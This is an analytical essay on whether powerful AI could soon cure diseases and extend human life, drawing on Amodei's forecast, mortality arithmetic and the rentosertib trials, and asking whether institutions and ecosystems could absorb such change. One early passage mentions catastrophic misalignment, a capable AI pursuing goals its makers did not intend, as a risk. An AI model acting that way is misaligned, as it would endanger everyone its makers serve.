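# Could powerful AI safely cure disease and extend human life, and could the world absorb the change?

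## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Medicine and public health have lengthened human life for well over a century, mostly by keeping people from dying young. Some AI developers and philosophers now expect artificial intelligence to speed up medical research so much that doctors could cure most diseases within a decade or two. They also think it might add many decades to life by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing, which is called radical life extension. Other writers worry less about whether the cures would work than about whether fisheries, forests, pension funds and parliaments could absorb so much change so quickly.

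The first of two claims to examine is that powerful AI could soon bring cures and much longer lives. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that outperforms top experts in most fields, works on its own for long periods and runs in millions of copies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he expects it to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has talked of the end of disease "within the next decade or so". In *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, Steele (2026) sets that remark beside some recent trial results, including a trial in which 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections after receiving insulin-producing cells made from stem cells. The philosopher Nick Bostrom looks further ahead, to superintelligence, meaning AI far more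 capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines it regrowing the lost neurons of Alzheimer's patients and restoring old people to youthful vigour.

The other claim is that gains like these could arrive faster than the world can absorb them. Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, uses the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "technological adolescence" for a phase in which a species has enough power to change or destroy its world but not enough wisdom to restrain itself reliably. The worry about longer life long predates today's AI. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argued that the mere prospect of extreme life extension could destabilise the global economy, and that one spectacular result in mice might be enough to do it. People who expected to live for centuries if they survived until the therapies arrived would spend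 more on ordinary medical care and avoid dangerous but necessary jobs, possibly decades before any therapy existed.

The two claims are compatible. The worry about absorption makes sense only if the hope about medicine is at least partly right, because new cures are unlikely to overwhelm the world if they keep arriving at the present rate.

### Three things "safely" can mean

People who ask whether AI could "safely" cure disease may have quite different dangers in mind.

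In the familiar sense, a treatment is safe if it does not injure the person who takes it. Clinical trials exist largely to test this. Treatments for ageing are harder to test than most because their benefits and some of their harms may take decades to appear.

A different danger comes from the AI that finds the treatment. Bostrom's list of possible failures includes catastrophic misalignment, in which a very capable AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Even a harmless cancer drug could come from a research programme that put everybody at risk.

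Another question is whether the treatment's spread would do lasting damage to nature or society once millions or billions of people use it, or once an engineered organism leaves the laboratory. Unequal access is part of this question. De Grey feared that rationing rejuvenation by ability to pay would lead to violence.

Success on one count is little evidence of success on the others. A pill that stopped ageing could be safe for patients and still bankrupt a pension system planned around deaths at 85. Drug regulators mostly judge harm to patients, so even a perfect record of approvals would leave much of the question open.

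### Two kinds of ecosystem, and how much each can absorb

The word "ecosystem" also has two meanings in this debate. Literally, it means the living world and the resources that people draw from it. Hagens often means it this way. His site, The Great Simplification, ties economic output to the energy, materials and ecological systems that sustain it, and describes humanity as already past several "planetary boundaries". These are scientists' estimates of how far people can disturb systems such as the climate and fresh water before the risks become serious.

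In the looser sense, an ecosystem is the network of institutions that people depend on, such as governments, courts, hospitals, insurers, schools and pension schemes. Amodei means this network when he doubts, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), whether our "social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" to wield the power of AI. Evidence about one kind of ecosystem doesn't apply to the other. A country could have plenty of water and farmland but an outdated retirement law, or the reverse.

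For both kinds, the useful idea is absorptive capacity, the rate of change a system can take without lasting damage. Suppose a fish stock grows back by 5% a year. Boats can take that 5% indefinitely, but if they take 15% the stock shrinks, however carefully each crew fishes. A pension scheme has a similar limit. Steele puts the recent gain in life expectancy at a couple of months per calendar year, and a government can keep up with that by raising the retirement age now and then. A gain of 20 years spread over a century would be an ordinary policy problem, but if it came within five years, the scheme would owe two extra decades of payments to people who had already stopped contributing.

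Biology largely fixes how fast a fish stock or a forest recovers, but institutions can raise their capacity in advance by hiring staff, saving money and writing rules. De Grey proposed that governments set resources aside early to shorten the period when therapies are scarce. They may not do so in time. In a 2026 essay on policy, Amodei judged the first government actions on AI to be at least a year out of step with the technology. The strains would probably also come at different times. De Grey argued that the economic shock could begin with the news of laboratory results, while overpopulation could not follow for many decades.

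Absorptive capacity is easier to define than to measure. There is no agreed unit for how much reform a legislature can manage in a year, and deciding what counts as "lasting damage" takes some judgement. A pension scheme that raises its retirement age has changed, for example, but most people wouldn't call it damaged.

### How to measure a life

Four measures come up constantly, and a good deal of confusion comes from swapping one for another.

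**Life expectancy** is the average number of years people would live at a given set of death rates. The usual version, period life expectancy, uses the death rates of one calendar year, as if people faced those rates from birth to death. Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap*, put the world figure for 2023 at 73.8 years. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it was 71.9. The lower figure doesn't mean that babies born in 2021 will die two years sooner, because they won't spend their whole lives under pandemic death rates. Cohort life expectancy follows the people born in a particular year through the death rates they actually face, so calculating it requires either waiting out their lifetimes or forecasting those rates.

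**Maximum lifespan** is the longest that any member of a species lives. The documented record for humans is 122 years. Life expectancy, which is an average, could rise a long way without anyone breaking that record, so "doubling the human lifespan" could mean doubling either one.

**Healthspan** is the number of years a person lives in good health. The closest population statistic is healthy life expectancy, which is life expectancy minus time lost to illness and disability, weighted by severity. Hay and colleagues found that it reached 63.1 years worldwide in 2023, leaving an average of 10.7 years of poor health, up from 8.8 in 1990. By their central estimates, this gap widened in 203 of 204 countries and territories, and much of the burden came from conditions that seldom kill, such as back pain, depression, anxiety and hearing loss. So far, medicine has been better at postponing death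 than at postponing illness. Whether that continues matters greatly to institutions, because thirty extra years of frailty would overwhelm hospitals and carers, while people with thirty extra healthy years could keep working.

**Mortality hazard** is the chance of dying in a given year. If it stays constant through life, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so a constant hazard of 1% a year gives a life expectancy of 100 years. To see why, picture a town that always has 100 inhabitants, with a newborn replacing anyone who dies. At 1% a year the town has one death a year on average, so each of the 100 places changes hands about once a century. In symbols, if $\lambda$ is the hazard, the share of people still alive after $t$ years is $S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$, and adding up those shares over all ages gives

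$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Lifespans in this imaginary population vary widely around the average. Half the people die before 70, about 37% reach 100, and roughly one in 150 reaches 500. Remaining life expectancy is 100 years at every age, so a 300-year-old can expect to live as many more years as a newborn.

In real people, the hazard changes with age. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, define ageing as the rise of the hazard with age. In the 16 populations they studied, the hazard is lowest somewhere between ages 5 and 15 and typically starts to climb steeply around 30. De Grey put the climb at about 10% per year of age in the range where most people die, so the hazard doubles roughly every seven years. His "escape velocity" follows from the same figure. If better treatment kept cutting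 death rates at every age by more than 10% a year, a person's own hazard would fall even as they got older.

Ending ageing would therefore flatten the curve, but accidents, infections and violence would still kill people at a constant rate. How long people lived would depend heavily on the level at which the curve flattened. Bostrom uses a hazard of 0.07% a year, typical of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, and gets a mean lifespan of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Efimov and colleagues freeze the hazard at the level of a 30-year-old in Switzerland and get a median of 1,759 years, the age by which half would have died. The mean for the Swiss case, which is the figure comparable with Bostrom's, would be about 2,500 years. With the hazard of a Swiss eight-year-old, the median rises above 10,000 years. Figures this large mostly reflect tiny differences in the death rate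 and the assumption that the rate would hold for millennia, so they should not be read as forecasts.

### Where the last century's gains came from

Life expectancy roughly doubled in the 20th century. Doubling it again would be a different kind of change, because preventing early deaths can raise life expectancy only so far. Suppose a quarter of all children die at birth and everyone else dies at 70. Life expectancy is then 52.5 years. If all the children are saved and also live to 70, it rises by 17.5 years to 70, though no adult lives longer than before. With no early deaths left to prevent, gaining another 17.5 years would require people to live to 87.5 on average.

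Actual records are messier but follow the same pattern. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) broke down life expectancy gains by age for people born in Switzerland between 1900 and 1938. On average, people born in each year lived 0.52 years longer than those born the year before. Lower mortality under age 5 added 0.24 years and lower mortality from ages 5 to 20 added 0.06, so more than half the gain came before adulthood. Lower mortality above age 60 added 0.11. For people born from 1939 to 2000, they forecast a gain of only 0.2 years per birth year, largely because so few children were still dying. When they assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as in their forecast, the gain rose to 0.32 years, still below the earlier 0.52.

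Those gains above 60 were real, but they are not necessarily evidence of slower ageing. Demographers distinguish the level of the hazard from its slope, which is how steeply it rises with age. A drug that cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by the same proportion lowers the whole curve, but the risk of death still doubles about every seven years. Slower ageing would lengthen that doubling time. Colchero, Aburto and colleagues (2021), in *The long lives of primates and the 'invariant rate of ageing' hypothesis*, found no evidence that this has happened in humans. Deaths moved to later ages, while the hazard kept climbing as steeply as before. Across 39 populations of humans and other primates, they also found that the rate of ageing varied far less within each genus than mortality among the young did. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, found that the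 death rates of different populations in industrialised countries converge at about age 95 to 100, and that this age has hardly changed in more than three decades, despite large falls in mortality among younger people.

None of this proves that there is a ceiling. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) notes that many experts in the 1960s thought mortality had little further to fall, shortly before better prevention and treatment of heart disease proved them wrong. People have also repeatedly outlived the limits researchers proposed. The evidence comes from populations that had no treatment for ageing, so it doesn't show what such a treatment would do. To estimate this, Efimov and colleagues modelled people with every cause of ageing removed except somatic mutations, the DNA changes that build up in the body's cells over a lifetime, and got a median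 lifespan of 146 to 194 years. In the model, brain and heart cells set the limit because they hardly divide and the body cannot easily replace them. This is one model with many assumptions, though Steele notes that several estimates of a limit fall near 150 years.

The 20th century is probably a poor precedent for what AI developers hope to do in the 21st. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing will take different interventions from those that prevented mostly childhood deaths. Powerful AI would have to slow ageing, which medicine has not yet done for any human population, and we can't estimate how likely that is by extending the old trend line.

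### Whose lives count

How much danger we should accept to get cures earlier depends partly on whose interests we count. On the person-affecting view, we judge a choice by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Delay then looks harmful, because people alive now will die waiting for the cure.

On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, even if their existence depends on the choice. This gives far more weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential, because such a catastrophe would affect every later generation as well as people alive now.

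Bostrom uses the person-affecting view in his model of when to launch superintelligence and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. A reader could therefore accept all of his arithmetic and still reject the policy.

### The cases

Several cases bear on the two claims. Amodei's forecast and two treatments now in human trials concern how fast medicine could move and what patients would risk. Research on gene drives, which push an engineered gene through a wild population, and on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules, raises the possibility that medical science could directly damage the living world. The sudden fall in death rates after 1945 is the closest historical parallel to a rapid gain in survival, and projections for a population that stopped ageing indicate roughly how quickly it would grow. Two critiques of speed follow, one about ecological limits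 and the other about institutions. Bostrom's model and two other analyses, one economic and one long-term, then weigh the harm of waiting against the risk from AI. The last case is Anthropic's decision in 2026 to slow its own work, which it had to make while theorists still disagreed about the right pace.

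## Amodei's forecast of a century of medicine in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei assumes that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon and asks what medicine would look like five to ten years later. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person can do through a computer, from ordering chemicals to telling a technician which experiment to run. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory robots. Each of its millions of copies works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or with the others. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

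### What more intelligence can't speed up

Amodei thinks that even millions of geniuses working at fifty times human speed couldn't finish the work of medicine in a few weeks. He borrows his reason from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, extra pilots add very little, so economists would say the marginal return to pilots is low. He wants people to think about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much faster a task goes if whoever is doing it is smarter, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

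He names five factors that could limit progress. Some processes in the outside world take a set amount of time, such as a cell culture that needs a week to grow. Data may be missing, and more thinking about the existing data can only partly make up for it. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that tiny measurement errors ruin any long-range forecast, even with enormous computing power. People also set limits through laws, habits and clinical trial rules, which he assumes a well-behaved AI would respect. Finally, the laws of physics impose absolute limits.

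Most of these limits loosen with time. Researchers might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they can now learn only from live animals, or design trials that need fewer patients. So Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back most in the early years, and AI to help find ways around them later. He also expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks this would matter less than people suppose because the other limits would remain.

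Some readers found this forecast much too cautious. In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter saw no reason why AI progress should stop near the level of top humans. Another thought human-like robots could speed up real-life experiments at least tenfold. They are right that nobody can prove in advance that a bottleneck is unavoidable, but that gives little basis for predicting a date. Amodei anticipated this complaint in a footnote, where he defends a "tame" forecast on the ground that his pace is "probably close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence".

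### From one great discovery a year to ten

Amodei pictures AI as a virtual biologist that invents new methods, designs experiments, and has robots or people run them, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for them, because they think it can analyse their data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that they are picturing only a tool for data analysis.

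Amodei's central claim is that most progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries. He guesses that there is about one a year and that together they account for more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, which re-engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more with enough talent, for four reasons. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Successful projects are often scrappy and poorly funded. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so teams could pursue them in parallel. Some also came years later than they could have. Scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years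 to turn it into a general editing tool.

That last example is weaker than it looks. In 1987, researchers noticed a strange repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. They worked out that it belonged to an immune system only in the mid-2000s, once they had sequenced enough viruses to see that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. Even a smarter biologist in 1990 would have lacked those sequences, so at least part of the delay came from missing data, which is one of Amodei's own limiting factors.

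Ten times as many major discoveries may not mean ten times as much progress. If major discoveries account for half of progress and everything else continues at today's pace, the overall rate would be 5.5 times the present one (half of ten plus half of one), or 55 years of progress in a decade. That is just within Amodei's range of 50 to 100 years. But this calculation assumes that the other work happens alongside the discoveries, when much of it comes afterwards. If a treatment takes ten years to discover and ten more to develop and test, cutting discovery to one year still leaves eleven, so none of the new treatments would have reached a patient a decade after powerful AI arrived. The forecast therefore needs development and testing to get much faster too.

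He has a similar reason for not predicting an even greater speed-up. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The first is at least as fast, but it leaves more time for each project. If a new therapy needs six rounds of experiments and each round takes six months, it will take at least three years, however intelligent the researchers are. But a thousand teams could each finish a therapy in those same three years.

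### Why a trial can be quick

Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle to such rapid progress. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but he thinks much of it occurs because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking.

The statistics support him. Suppose half the patients with some cancer die within a year. If a new drug cuts that to 47%, a trial needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the effect from chance. If the drug cuts it to 10%, about 20 people in each group are enough. Doubling the effect cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter, so a cure is far easier to detect than a slight improvement.

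Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators cleared in nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough. In his view, medicine could change radically within the decade if a typical drug took about a year from start to finish and needed a few attempts, and if many programmes ran at once. He adds that medicine has an unusually good record of getting its inventions used.

The vaccines were an easy case in some ways. The virus was so widespread that people in the trials caught it within weeks, which let researchers count infections early. A large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but it doesn't make a slow disease develop faster. It also doesn't help much in detecting rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, researchers must treat about 30,000 people, however well the drug works. Rentosertib,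 a lung drug designed with AI, and ER-100, an attempt to rejuvenate cells in the eye, are now in human trials, where the pace depends largely on how quickly patients' bodies respond.

### What he expects to come of it

Amodei warns that his list of results follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. He expects the following within five to ten years of powerful AI:

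- Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, though drug-resistant hospital bacteria may hold out.
- Cancer cases and cancer deaths both fall by 95% or more, with some rare and difficult cancers remaining.
- Genetic diseases become preventable or curable.
- Doctors can prevent Alzheimer's disease, though damage that has already happened may be very hard to reverse.
- Treatment improves greatly for most other conditions, including diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease.
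- People gain much more control over their weight, appearance and reproduction.
- The human lifespan doubles, to about 150 years.

Amodei thinks these medical advances would make pensions and public health care easier to pay for, because the balance between workers and retired people would shift toward workers and productivity would grow faster. That seems plausible if people who live longer also work longer, but much less so if people who live to 150 still retire at 65.

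### Would the lifespan really double?

Most of the list extends what medicine already does. The last item, doubling life expectancy to 150, is different and has the shortest argument. As quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, Amodei points out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, and he calls another doubling "on trend".

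Life expectancy grew by 35 years in the 20th century, and another 35 would bring it to 110. To get 150, Amodei has to assume that it grows by doubling, and a single doubling is weak evidence for that. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) makes a similar calculation for the whole world, where each year of the 20th century added about a quarter of a year to life expectancy. At that rate, the world would reach 91 by 2100 and pass 150 in the middle of the 24th century.

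The rise in average lifespan from 40 to 75 also barely changed maximum lifespan, but if the average reached 150, the typical person would live 28 years longer than the oldest human on record.

In October 2024, the month the essay appeared, *Nature Aging* published a much less hopeful reading of the trend by S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health in Chicago, and colleagues. They examined data from 1990 to 2019 for countries with long-lived populations. Average life expectancy rose but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Deaths became concentrated in a narrower range of ages, and gains in life expectancy slowed. The sportärztezeitung article *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* reports their estimate that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. Olshansky and his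 colleagues concluded that radical life extension this century is unlikely unless medicine can slow ageing considerably.

A simplified life table helps explain the slowdown. It uses the Gompertz law, under which the risk of dying rises steadily with age. This pattern holds for every mammal, according to Works in Progress' *The perks of being a mole rat*. If the chance of dying is 1% a year at age 60 and rises by 10% with each further year of age, life expectancy is 77.6 years. Now suppose that medicine prevents the same share of deaths at every age.

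| Share of deaths prevented at every age | Life expectancy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 years | – |
| 25% | 80.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 50% | 84.9 years | 7.3 years |
| 95% | 109.0 years | 31.4 years |
| 99.9% | 150.1 years | 72.5 years |

Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in many rich countries, so the second row approximates the effect of curing all cancer. The gain is only three years because a woman saved from cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's risk of heart disease, stroke and pneumonia. Preventing a quarter of deaths lowers her overall risk to what it was three years earlier. (Real diseases don't cause an equal share of deaths at every age, so actual gains would differ somewhat.) Even if the 95% reduction Amodei forecasts for cancer applied to every cause of death, including car crashes, life expectancy would reach only 109.

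Slowing ageing would raise life expectancy much more. If, from age 30, the chance of dying rose half as fast as it does now, life expectancy in the same population would be about 112, higher than if 95% of all deaths were prevented. An average of 150 would require the risk of dying to double about every 24 years instead of every seven. In Efimov and colleagues' model, people lived roughly that long only when every cause of ageing except DNA mutations was removed.

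Amodei expects the trend to continue even though the interventions will have to differ from those of the last century, because he thinks long, smooth trends are always made of very different parts. He also sees no reason to think humans are at a theoretical limit, since drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and some turtles live 200 years.

The turtles show that an animal's body can last that long. But turtles have evolved to develop durable bodies from the embryo onwards, while a drug would have to make an adult human's body similarly durable. The rodent evidence is closer to what doctors would need, though it may not apply to humans. *Extending maximal human lifespan*, a chapter from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, describes lifespan gains of up to 50% as easy to achieve in laboratory mice. It also raises the possibility that humans, as the longest-lived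 primates, are already close to their natural limit. A 50% gain in humans would raise an average lifespan of 75 years to about 112.

Despite their differences, Olshansky and Amodei both think that big gains depend on treating ageing itself, and Olshansky told TIME that this would take entirely new strategies. Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for longevity research, replied to the *Nature Aging* paper in *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*. It argues that past medicine mostly treated the symptoms of ageing, so its record is weak evidence about treatments aimed at the causes. That is fair, but the site also acknowledges that no such treatment is yet in widespread clinical use. Either way, the past trend in life expectancy can't justify Amodei's figure of 150 years.

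### The slow feedback from human bodies

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that people who expect AI to cure death have drawn the wrong lesson from chatbots. Language models learned from billions of examples of human writing, and no comparable data exists for the chemistry of human bodies across ages, sexes and illnesses. The models also improved because people could read an answer and rate it in seconds. Even if an AI designed a drug that slowed ageing, confirming that it worked and checking for thousands of possible side effects would take years or decades. Miller sees no way to speed that up, however clever the AI.

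Miller's critics answer that an AI could learn from huge numbers of miniature experiments on human tissue, from short-lived animals, or from detailed simulations of the body. Miller finds this wildly speculative, since biology has no simple first principles from which to simulate a person. He is probably right about simulation for now. Tissue and animal experiments are more promising, but they would mainly improve the choice of drugs to test, and those drugs would still have to be tested in people.

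Amodei agrees that ageing research needs faster feedback. He guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that changes within months and predicts how long someone will live. Ageing clocks, statistical models that estimate biological age from measurements such as blood proteins, are attempts at one. With a reliable one, researchers could test a drug in a year by checking whether people's biological age had fallen.

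A measurement used in place of the outcome that matters is called a surrogate marker, and such markers have misled doctors before. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When researchers later tested the drugs in a trial, they steadied the heartbeat, but more patients died on them than on placebo. A clock could mislead in the same way if a drug changed the blood proteins without affecting ageing. Researchers have to test whether a clock is reliable by treating people and waiting to see who dies, at least once and probably for each new kind of drug.

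Miller overstates the problem, because the wait needn't always be decades. About one in ten 85-year-olds dies each year. If a drug halved that, a two-year trial with fewer than 300 people in each group would probably detect it. Such a trial would be good evidence that the drug helps the very old. It would provide little evidence about the harm to someone who starts taking it at 40 and continues for half a century, and none about whether anybody will reach 150. Amodei concedes in another footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years and not know it yet.

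### The forecast in late 2026

Amodei's predicted dates hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 essay put the full list 7 to 12 years away if AI developed quickly, which means 2031 to 2036. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", again 2031 to 2036. That essay mainly calls for slower AI development. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes a clip from that November in which Amodei sounds more certain, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

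The doubled lifespan is missing from both statements. Amodei had defended it at Davos in January 2025, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He reasoned that if doubling the lifespan would ordinarily take a century, and AI can fit a century of biology into five to ten years, the doubling could come that soon. The claim that AI can speed up research this much is at least an argument about how research works. But Olshansky and colleagues dispute the starting assumption that unaided scientists would double the lifespan in 100 years.

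Amodei's company, Anthropic, has also begun to test the part of his theory about discovery. In the spring of 2026 it formed a biology research group with its own laboratory, and *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) links the project directly to his essay. The announcement, dated 23 September, described a set of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria, with repeated DNA sequences nearby that resemble CRISPR's. Nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* that about 950 agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, had gone through more than 200,000 sequences, and that researchers then confirmed the find in the laboratory. The company said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

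A dispute over who made the discovery first followed within days. Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the team had also been sharing its unpublished research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. Rodríguez Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company suggested.

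If he is right about the steering, the episode is weaker evidence for a virtual biologist that works on its own. It would still be evidence of speed, because the agents' search took 21 hours. But searching databases is the part of biology where intelligence was always likely to help most, and human scientists did all the laboratory work. Scientists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA in 1987, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it 36 years later, in 2023. For Amodei's forecast to come true, many discoveries at once would have to go from first observation to approved medicine in less than ten years.

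## Rentosertib and ER-100 in human trials

Half of the people who develop idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Rentosertib is an experimental pill for the disease, and the first reported drug for which AI chose both the protein to block and the molecule that blocks it. Its developer, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, found the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost eleven years later, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). Insilico's AI was far weaker than the kind Amodei has in mind, so this timeline is poor evidence against his forecast. A more useful question is which parts of it the AI shortened.

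### How AI chose the target and the molecule

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico searched for a drug target. The company's software combined molecular data from patients' diseased tissue with maps of how proteins interact and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records, then ranked genes by how promising they looked as targets. To test the method, the researchers trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it could pick out the targets that drug companies took up afterwards.

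People restricted the search to kinases, a class of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off and that chemists know how to block. They also filtered for novelty. The top result was a kinase called TNIK. Biologists had already connected TNIK with several processes that drive scarring, and chemists had already made at least two molecules that block it, but nobody had studied it as a treatment target for this disease. The AI had found an overlooked candidate in existing knowledge, and it is useful to be able to do that quickly.

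A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape was already known. Chemists chose which ones to make and tested them. The first promising molecules bound TNIK tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of changes produced rentosertib. The work took about 18 months from finding the target to naming a candidate for the safety studies that come before human trials. According to Insilico Medicine's own figures (2025), this early stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, and the company's projects needed only 60 to 200 molecules each.

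Researchers then gave the drug to 78 healthy volunteers in a Phase 1 trial, which raised no serious safety concerns.

### Seventy-one patients for twelve weeks

The next trial, Phase 2a, mainly tested safety in people with the disease. Doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what. The adverse events below come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

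| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 patients (18%) |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 patients (11%) |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 patients (22%) |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 patients (39%) |

The researchers looked for a benefit by measuring forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It normally declines as the disease advances, and the drugs on the market only slow the decline. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 ml on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml.

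With groups this small, the averages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 10.9 ml to a gain of 185.9 ml in the 60 mg group, and from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml on placebo. Combined, these intervals suggest that the drug's effect was roughly between 10 ml worse and nearly 250 ml better than placebo. The result is promising, but it doesn't quite rule out the possibility that the drug does nothing for the lungs.

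Insilico described serious adverse events as rare, yet 7 of the 18 patients on the most promising dose had one, compared with 3 of the 17 on placebo. People with a fatal lung disease have serious medical events whatever they take, and the difference could easily be chance, but it could also be a real harm. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the main side effects that led patients to stop treatment. Insilico said that all the adverse events cleared up once people came off the drug.

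Only a larger and longer trial can settle either question. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced one in July 2026. In this Phase 3 trial, 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. The company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and have first results in December 2029. It plans to use about 50 sites, so each would have to find roughly one patient every four months. Insilico's founder and co-chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI helps a great deal until a company has a drug candidate, but that the company then moves at the same speed as others.

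### What the ageing clocks measured

Zhavoronkov wants rentosertib to treat more than lung disease. Insilico's software had also linked TNIK to ageing, and he calls the lung disease a "gateway indication", meaning a first approved use that could lead to others. In *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (September 2026), Zhavoronkov and colleagues analysed blood samples from the Phase 2a trial to see whether the patients had become biologically younger.

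They used six ageing clocks, all based on blood proteins. Researchers build the simplest kind by measuring these proteins in many people and training a model to estimate each person's age from them. If a 67-year-old's proteins look like those of a typical 70-year-old, the clock gives a biological age of 70. For other clocks, researchers train the model to predict a person's risk of death, which it reports as an age.

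The analysis covered 42 of the 71 patients, with 9 to 11 in each group. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports measurements of 2,841 proteins before treatment and after two, four and twelve weeks. All six clocks shifted towards a younger age in treated patients and changed little in the placebo group. Öz (2026) reported in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* that, at week four, the clocks trained on age showed reductions of 2.71 to 3.46 years in patients taking 60 mg once a day. Zhavoronkov put the largest significant reduction at six years.

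The pattern as a whole is unlikely to be due to chance. Six clocks, three doses and three dates after treatment began make 54 comparisons, and 21 of them were statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the patients' labels at random, an average of 0.15 were significant. So the drug very probably changed the patients' blood, but it is much harder to tell whether the change had anything to do with ageing.

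But many proteins that differ between young and old people also differ between healthy and sick people of the same age. A drug that reduced scarring and inflammation would lower the biological age readings even if it didn't affect ageing. One of the journal's reviewers called this the central problem with the study. The researchers answered that changes in lung capacity and changes in biological age were only weakly related, so better lungs couldn't fully explain the result. The reviewer replied that lung capacity is an incomplete measure of health, since a patient could have less inflammation throughout the body without breathing out any more air. The reviewer's point seems right, and the researchers eventually removed or softened their anti-ageing claims.

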